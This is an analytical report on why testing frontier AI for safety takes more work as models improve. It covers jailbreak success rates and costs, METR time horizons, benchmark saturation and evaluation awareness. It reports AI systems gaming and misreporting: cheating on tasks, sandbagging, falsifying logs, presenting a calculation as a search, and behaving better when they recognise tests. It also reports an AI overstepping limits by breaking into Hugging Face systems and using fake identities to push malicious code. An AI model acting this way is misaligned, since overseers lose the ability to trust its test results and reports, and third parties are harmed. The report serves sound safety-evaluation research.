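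Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in breaking AI models, publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these attempts succeeded. The hardest model to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% per attempt, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. If attempts were independent, a tester would need about 25 for a 95% chance of breaking Nemotron at least once, and about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

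Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and differ in skill. Only about a quarter of the participants broke anything. Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of how much more testing a well-defended model needs before a lack of successful attempts is good evidence that it is secure.

Gray Swan also runs a fixed set of attacks on each new release. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't be combined with AISI's hours into one trend across generations, because AISI measured the time an expert needs to devise a new attack, not the success rate of a standard set.

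### Capability or investment?

Newer models are usually more capable and better defended, so either could explain the rise from ten minutes to seven hours. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a Gray Swan contest. The relation was slightly positive, but capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says that more capable models tend to be a bit more robust, but that the fortyfold gain came from companies' targeted investment in safeguards. AISI adds that a more capable model can even be easier to break if the weaker model monitoring it cannot keep up.

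*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) supports this with prices. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would pay to find one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found below $14,000 |
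| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found below $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber attacks alone |

A lack of capability does not explain the low figures well, since the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had topped Artificial Analysis' index of overall capability. FAR.AI credits the two strongest results to more than a year of steady work on layered defences, and says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type for which a defence already exists. Its prices assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. A skilled attacker could find many more ways in, so the search's lack of success up to $14,000 is little evidence of what an expert would need to spend.

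Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and worked on both the Go studies and the scaling study, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The Go results are good grounds for that pessimism, but a company that hosts its own model has options KataGo's developer did not use, such as a second system that screens the first.

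Tests of a single model, GPT-6.2 Astra, separate capability from safeguards most clearly. Before the model's release, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions that shared the same underlying model but had different protections. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with the outer filters switched off, that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them, which required no change in capability. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

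The older GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests with its filters off, so the newer model had temporarily lost that protection. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a good result for one generation will hold for the next, and it may not even hold for the same model over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that a released model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models it tracked in October and early November 2026 were stable, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to about 57%. As with Waymo's updates, change in the system, rather than its skill, makes the extra testing necessary.

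Capability still indirectly affects how much work assurance takes. Companies concentrate their defences where a capable model could do the most damage, which is why biology is so much better protected than other subjects. More capable models therefore get stronger safeguards, which take longer to test. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they should improve as models become more capable. A regulator could require this year's models to resist attack for ten hours and next year's for a hundred, but nobody has yet established which figure would be enough.

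## Testing frontier models before release

A company needs strong safeguards against biological misuse only if its model could seriously help someone make a weapon. Otherwise, showing that the model lacks this ability is enough. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). It is usually the easiest safety argument to make, because the company only has to show that the model fails at tasks the harm would require.

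Once a model can cause a given harm, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues suggest arguing instead that outside controls such as monitoring would stop the model, or that the model can be trusted not to cause harm even though it could. For much stronger systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. Each of these arguments needs evidence that an inability argument does not.

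### When a developer can no longer rule out a capability

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, so it released the model with tighter security against theft of the weights and with filters aimed at weapons requests.

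Ruling out a capability takes the most testing when a model is close to the danger level. If, for illustration, a company treats a 50% success rate on some type of task as dangerous, about ten tasks are enough to distinguish a model that succeeds 20% of the time from one at the threshold. This takes about 90 tasks if the model succeeds 40% of the time, and about 2,400 if it succeeds 48% of the time. At 80%, ten tasks are enough again, but they now show that the company can't argue the model is safe because it lacks the capability. This testing effort therefore rises and then falls as models improve, while the lasting increase in effort comes from the safety arguments the company has to make instead.

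Anthropic's 2026 risk reports concern another capability, automating research and development. In February the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and counted one missing answer as negative. METR based its agreement mainly on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

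By August the margin had narrowed. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and even a small margin of error in that estimate makes it impossible to show that the true figure is below two.

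### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task with much the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so successes in two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours.

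For each model, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the task's length, t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is 50%. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The left side is 1.39 for the one-hour tasks and −1.39 for the four-hour tasks, so it reaches zero halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, at two hours. The model's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

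The same curve gives this model a 5% chance of completing a task of nearly nine hours, which may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. A developer who wants to rule out a harm therefore has to look well beyond the 50% horizon, where the fit depends on the longest tasks.

High reliability is also difficult to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, with very few faults in them. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at a given task length would take about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in METR's set, across all lengths.

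Running the tests takes less time than checking the results. METR has the model attempt each task six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all, which should take about a day. In practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated.

### Where the tasks run out

The curve needs tasks that the model usually fails, because only those tasks can limit the estimate from above. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

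Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more when models are near the limit of what the tasks can measure. When METR (2026) corrected an error in its fitting method, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. METR enlarged its task set in January, but a month later METR (2026) described the new version as nearly saturated. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

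Longer tasks would raise the limit, but building them and timing people on them takes more work. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If METR needs the same number of tasks and attempts at each new length, the cost of timing them rises in proportion to the horizon, an elasticity of 1. It could rise faster, because METR needs successful attempts and people also fail at long tasks. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part. But METR can reuse each measured time for every later model.

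Time may be a tighter limit than money. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Someone working 40 hours a week completes about 750 hours of work in 131 days. If the trend continued until horizons reached 750 hours, they would double again while one person completed a single task of that length. METR would have to start timing people long before it needed the result, or estimate how long they would take.

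Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that METR's time horizon measure relies more on estimates of human completion times for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times would matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure is therefore good enough for judging the pace of progress, but an argument that a model is incapable of a dangerous task depends on the model's level of capability, which is less certain.

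The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian found that models get from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An elasticity based on time horizons therefore depends on where on the scale it is measured.

The measurements that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 added far longer tasks and some open-ended ones, but this did not end the difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR staff judged useful. A program can mark most of the older tasks, but a person has to judge every attempt at work like this, and the judging has to be repeated for each new model.

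METR has also tried to measure AI's usefulness directly, by comparing how fast developers work with and without it. By early 2026, many developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low, since the people who benefit most are the least willing to give AI up. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruitment harder. Higher pay could therefore solve some of the problem, but developers were reluctant to work without AI because the tools had become more useful.

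### Why benchmarks saturate

Most tests have a fixed top score and lose their value when several models get close to it. On MMLU, the exam used in the calibration studies, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, according to Lee, and developers have mostly stopped reporting the result. Its intended successor, Humanity's Last Exam, came out in early 2025, when the best model Lee lists scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%.

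Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical error in that gap:

saturation = exp(−(gap ÷ error)²).

A value near 1 means that the test cannot separate the top models, and the researchers counted 0.7 or more as high.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the top scores on such a test were 92% and 90%, the error would be about 4 percentage points and the index 0.78, so the test would count as saturated. Using all 10,000 questions, the error would be 0.4 points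 and the index practically zero. When the researchers tried the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and larger tests were less saturated than small ones. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a test with more questions has a smaller error. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to settle the matter. Tests that asked for written answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests.

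About 43% of benchmarks from the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Test makers therefore have to replace even recent benchmarks, though the study can't show whether new benchmarks become saturated faster than older ones did.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good if it means models have mastered a useful task. When models saturate a test of dangerous skills, however, a developer can no longer use that test to argue that they are safe because they lack those skills. A saturated hacking test is still good evidence that a model can hack, but it does not show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

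Hacking tests have become obsolete especially quickly. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that its AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). A harder test could ask models to find serious flaws that nobody has published, which they can't have learned about in training. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A test with 50 of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone ran a model. Canal would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

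### Short deadlines and limited access

Axios also found problems that money for better tests would not solve. Some outside testers said they now had days to examine a model before release instead of weeks. Several testing groups often have to share one connection with a usage cap, so they cannot finish large evaluations in time. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon even once it has access, so with only a few days it would have to leave out tasks or checks.

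Higher capability does not directly cause either problem, since a company could give testers more time with a strong model than with a weak one. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames the voluntary arrangement, under which testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. Competition probably also shortens the deadlines.

However, a lack of time is a bigger problem when testing more capable models. Two days may be enough to show that a model fails at every dangerous task, but too little to learn how well a model conceals cheating over a week of work. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025 already went beyond testing what the model could do. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be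 misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to stronger models would take considerable work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios, the models acted autonomously. METR has since investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

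Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a related case. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Once a model can break into computer systems, testers need isolated computers, limits on its internet access, and people or programs to watch what it does. A model without that ability does not have to be contained. These protections also need testing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems.

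Strict isolation can make the results less useful, because a model in a sealed copy of the internet faces a different task from one on the real internet and may detect that it is being tested. But testing on the real internet exposes other people to the experiment. When Canal raised the problem of buying unpublished software flaws, one AI company replied that its model could look for new ones online. That would avoid the cost of buying flaws but shift the risk to the software's owners.

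Containment is one of the clearest cases in which greater capability itself makes assurance more work. Nobody has published how much more, so we cannot tell whether this work grows faster than capability.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a misaligned model could do harm before its public release. This would give testers more time, but they would have to repeat their work as the model changed, and contain versions that had not finished their safety training.

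### Old capabilities get cheaper to test

While these costs rise, the computation for a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Cottier estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, though that pace may not continue. Even at the slowest rate, a set of test runs that costs $1 million today would cost about $111,000 in a year and $12,000 in two, using newer models with the same score.

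This makes it much easier to run many tests on an older level of capability. It helps less with the newest models, which often perform better the more computation testers give them. It also does not reduce the pay of the people who time long tasks or investigate cheating.

Cottier argues that testers cannot wait for testing to become cheaper. Thorough testing of the leading models may cost millions of dollars a year, but the same abilities soon become cheap enough for many more people to use. A dangerous ability that costs $10,000 per attempt when it first appears would cost about $1,100 after one year if the price fell ninefold annually. The tests are therefore most expensive when they could give governments and companies the most warning.

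Models can also gain abilities after release without any change to their weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) divides these gains into more computation at the time of use, better software around the model, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. In one example, a new way of combining answers let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. An inability argument based on the small model without this method would not have accounted for the gain.

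They also argue that some complex systems, such as teams of agents with many tools, gain more from a better base model. Developers would then have to try more arrangements with each generation, and might still miss the one an attacker finds. The proposed remedy is to make a narrower claim, about what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time rather than the most it could do. A claim about a criminal with $5,000 and a month is much easier to test, but developers have to revise it as computation gets cheaper.

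### What a clean test record can show

The harms discussed so far depend on what a model can do. Some regulators also want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. In a position paper from May, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no test of outward behaviour can establish this. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

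The argument is correct for a perfect concealer, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of a hidden objective after testing = odds before × P(clean record if hidden) ÷ P(clean record if absent).

If a model is certain to pass every test whether or not it has the objective, passing tests doesn't change the odds that it has the objective. Passing lowers those odds if a model with the objective sometimes fails. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 9, a model without the objective always passes, and a model with it has an independent 1% chance of failing each test. A model with the objective then has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, so passing them all lowers the odds to about 1 to 180. If the chance of failing each test is 1 in 10,000 instead, passing all 300 lowers the odds only to about 1 to 9.3.

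Behavioural tests can provide evidence that a model is not hiding something, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the model could hide it. Weak models are presumably bad at hiding things. If stronger models are better at it, the number of tests needed for the same confidence rises with capability, and no number is enough once concealment is perfect. Testers cannot measure how often a model gives itself away if it has never done so. They can train a model to hide something and measure how often it gives itself away, but another model might hide things better.

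Seth and Sankarapu call their view of a widening gap a judgement about the direction of events rather than a proven trend. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability, but for hidden objectives they want regulators to require evidence from inside the model as well. They cite research in which simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Those classifiers learned from known examples of deception, so they might miss a kind not in the examples. Outside testers also rarely get the access to weights and internal activity that the method needs.

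### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR got unusually good access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

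Some of the gaps in the published evidence were Anthropic's choice. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, citing the risk of helping other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. A company could impose the same limits on an assessment of a weak model, though it would have less reason to worry about revealing valuable methods.

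Fuller access would not have removed all the uncertainty. The best estimate from Anthropic's capability index was a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the best estimate to 1.4. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, and that progress on well-specified tasks might not carry over to ordinary work.

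Anthropic's own researchers had the unredacted evidence and were also very unsure how to interpret much of it. Publishing everything would have let outsiders check METR's reasoning, but Anthropic would still have needed harder tests and a better way to relate test scores to real research.

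## Models that recognise when they are being tested

Harder tests and fuller access help only if a model behaves in tests as it would in ordinary use. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, may behave differently in the two. This makes each test weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use, whereas rare failures and strict standards only increase the number of tests developers must run.

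### What a pass is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe model passes every test, while an unsafe model passes every test it recognises and has a 10% chance of passing any other. If the unsafe model never recognises a test, the safe model is 10 times as likely to pass. If the unsafe model recognises half of all tests, its chance of passing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the safe model is only 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, times as likely to pass. A pass is then much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

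The ratios multiply if the tests are independent, so three passes at 10 to 1 give 1,000 to 1. Recognition raises the number of passes needed:

| Share of tests recognised | One pass favours "safe" by | Passes needed for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 to 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 12 |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 74 |
| 99% | 1.01 to 1 | 765 |

Once a model often recognises tests, the number of passes needed depends on the share of tests it fails to recognise. If recognition rises from 90% to 99%, that share falls from 10% to 1%, and testing takes about ten times as long.

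It is generous to assume that a model recognises each test independently, because tests from one developer tend to share a format, tools and writing style. A model that recognises one will probably recognise others. In the extreme case, an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising every test and a 50% chance of recognising none. It has at least a 50% chance of a perfect record however many tests there are, so a perfect record can never favour "safe" by more than 2 to 1. To reach 1,000 to 1, the chance of the model recognising every test would have to be below one in 1,000, and adding more tests of the same kind does not lower that chance.

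### How often models recognise tests

In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn says that his group at Apollo Research first saw a model remark unprompted that it was being tested when they evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The best comparison of a weaker and a stronger system comes from the training of OpenAI's o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) gave the same alignment tests, which look for deception and similar misconduct, to versions of the model from early and late in its reinforcement learning. The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning identified an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage of training aimed only at capability and included no alignment tasks.

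Metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the task, also became more common. It increased even on a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

If o3 recognised a test only when it wrote that it had, the rise from 2% to 20.6% would increase the number of passes needed in the worked example from four to six. But a model may recognise far more tests than it mentions. Williams and colleagues measured both in GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read the complete record of each conversation or task and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. Other monitors searched the original model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming:

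| Source | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

For the scheming tests, a recognition rate of 26.8% would mean seven passes in the worked example, and a rate of 99.99% would mean about 77,000. The lower rate is probably too optimistic, and the higher one is surely too pessimistic because the judging copy was given the whole record and asked a direct question. The gap between them reflects how little anyone knows about what the model has noticed while it is doing the task. The assumption of independence looks doubtful too, because the judging copy relied largely on obvious features that many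 tests share, such as exam-style questions.

Researchers can also look for unstated recognition in a model's internal activity. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, did this for models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal state on about 200 prompts, some suggesting a test and some suggesting ordinary use, and took the average difference between the two groups as a "probe". They used this probe to sort 400 other prompts. Its AUROC score is the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary-use prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger models had scores further from 0.5, and the researchers fitted a power law to the trend.

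The trend is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers left out the Qwen family, which did not follow it, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did not fit the pattern in its own family. They count 15 models in four families but name only ten from those families. They also tried a probe at every layer and kept the best, so larger models, which have more layers, had more chances of a high score. One model's score changed substantially with the template used to format its prompts. A power law also can't continue for long here, because the distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5.

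A probe can also succeed even if the model never uses the distinction. One of the training prompts is a direct question about whether the model knows it is being evaluated, so the probe may partly detect the topic of evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar signal in six newer open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer of each, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

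According to reports from 2026, models are getting better at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, describes a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within months. OpenAI wrote in June, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that models had become increasingly able to tell when they were being tested. Its December account of its methods, *How we measure alignment* (2026), treats evaluation awareness as part of external validity, which is whether test results hold outside the test.

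It seems fairly clear that test recognition makes assurance harder as capability grows, but the evidence is too limited to establish whether the difficulty grows faster than capability. The o3 figures come from a single training run, and the probe study uses parameter count in place of capability.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

Real models are less consistent than the unsafe model in the worked example, which is assumed to behave well whenever it recognises a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents decide what to do when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. It compares six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and finds that all six did worse in the tests.

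The models' beliefs about what the test was for seem to explain the gap, which was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the correct objective changed its performance substantially, and telling it a wrong one had a substantial effect in the opposite direction. An agent that thinks the examiner wants the task finished regardless of the consequences might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

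Tests also become less informative when safe models misread them and fail, causing false alarms. Suppose a safe model passes only 70% of tests for this reason, while an unsafe one still passes 10%. A pass is now 7 times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one, down from 10 times. A failure, which used to prove that a model was unsafe, is now only 3 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the safe one. A developer who requires three passes in a row would reject the safe model about two times in three.

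A small experiment on two Claude models found the more worrying pattern. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task built to tempt models into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The last column gives the number of runs a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing the model cheat at least once:

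| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Runs needed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 4 → 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 8 → 42 |

When the newer model is aware that it is being tested, finding the same fault takes about five times as much effort. This result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the model learned from the added line both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

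More reasoning about oversight, or metagaming, does not reliably go with better behaviour. In one of the o3 tests, it increased during capability training while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the model at the end of that training with the version OpenAI released. On a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test of falsifying a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The second result could be a success for safety training, but the researchers can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had only stopped writing this reasoning down.

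The same doubt affects attempts to train bad behaviour away. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that training cut covert misbehaviour across 26 tests from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Stated awareness of the tests also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini, and the researchers think this probably explains part of the improvement. If the models always said when they recognised a test, the extra aware runs could account for at most 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points for o3 and 4.6 of the 8.4 for o4-mini. Most of o3's improvement would then be real, but this is a strong assumption because models may recognise a test without saying so.

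### Tests that resemble real use

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments in peralice's benchmark, a set of deliberate traps, but it did cheat on a task from a public programming benchmark whose scoring had accidental flaws. One task is weak evidence, but it suggests that a less artificial test can reveal behaviour that the traps miss.

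OpenAI's method goes further by replaying real conversations with a new model, so nobody has to invent the situation. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users seem to have been trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Replay also gives forecasts that OpenAI can check after release. The typical forecast of how often a kind of misbehaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least that factor, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. However, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many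 of the rates hardly changed, and replay was more useful for those that did change.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does a sum in its web browser tool and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live product, which OpenAI can probably fix.

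Replay is harder for agents, because one task can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files and websites, and an unreleased model can't safely take them on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of each action, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulation for the real continuation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

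This is a strong result, but it shows only that one judge, GPT-5.4, could not tell the difference, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge. A more capable model might notice something GPT-5.4 missed. Developers would then have to repeat the check for each generation and perhaps improve the simulation, so greater capability would itself make testing more work. Simulating an agent's surroundings already takes much more work than replaying a chat, and longer tasks contain more details that could look wrong.

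Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The results are good enough for a rough independent check. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data, and they identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time.

### Evidence from real use and from inside the model

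Measuring models after release removes the need for realistic tests, because the use is real. It exposed the calculator error and showed Hsu and Arnesen that their safety tests were making models look worse than they were. OpenAI now intends to track the gap between test results and real use directly. The drawback, as with driverless cars, is that users meet the failures first, which may be acceptable for a fake web search but not for a catastrophe. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can also behave well in real use because it believes it is being monitored, in which case it might not behave well where it believes it isn't.

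Many of these measurements depend on reading the model's reasoning, because its actions alone often do not reveal an intention to deceive. The forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it had recognised a test, but its written reasoning showed no sign of this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

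Developers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activity, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to second-hand figures from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, suppressing one internal signal that separates tests from ordinary conversation cut the model's stated awareness of being tested from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If those figures are right, the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. At a rate of 9%, a tester needs 32 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misaligned behaviour at least once, and at 1% about 300.

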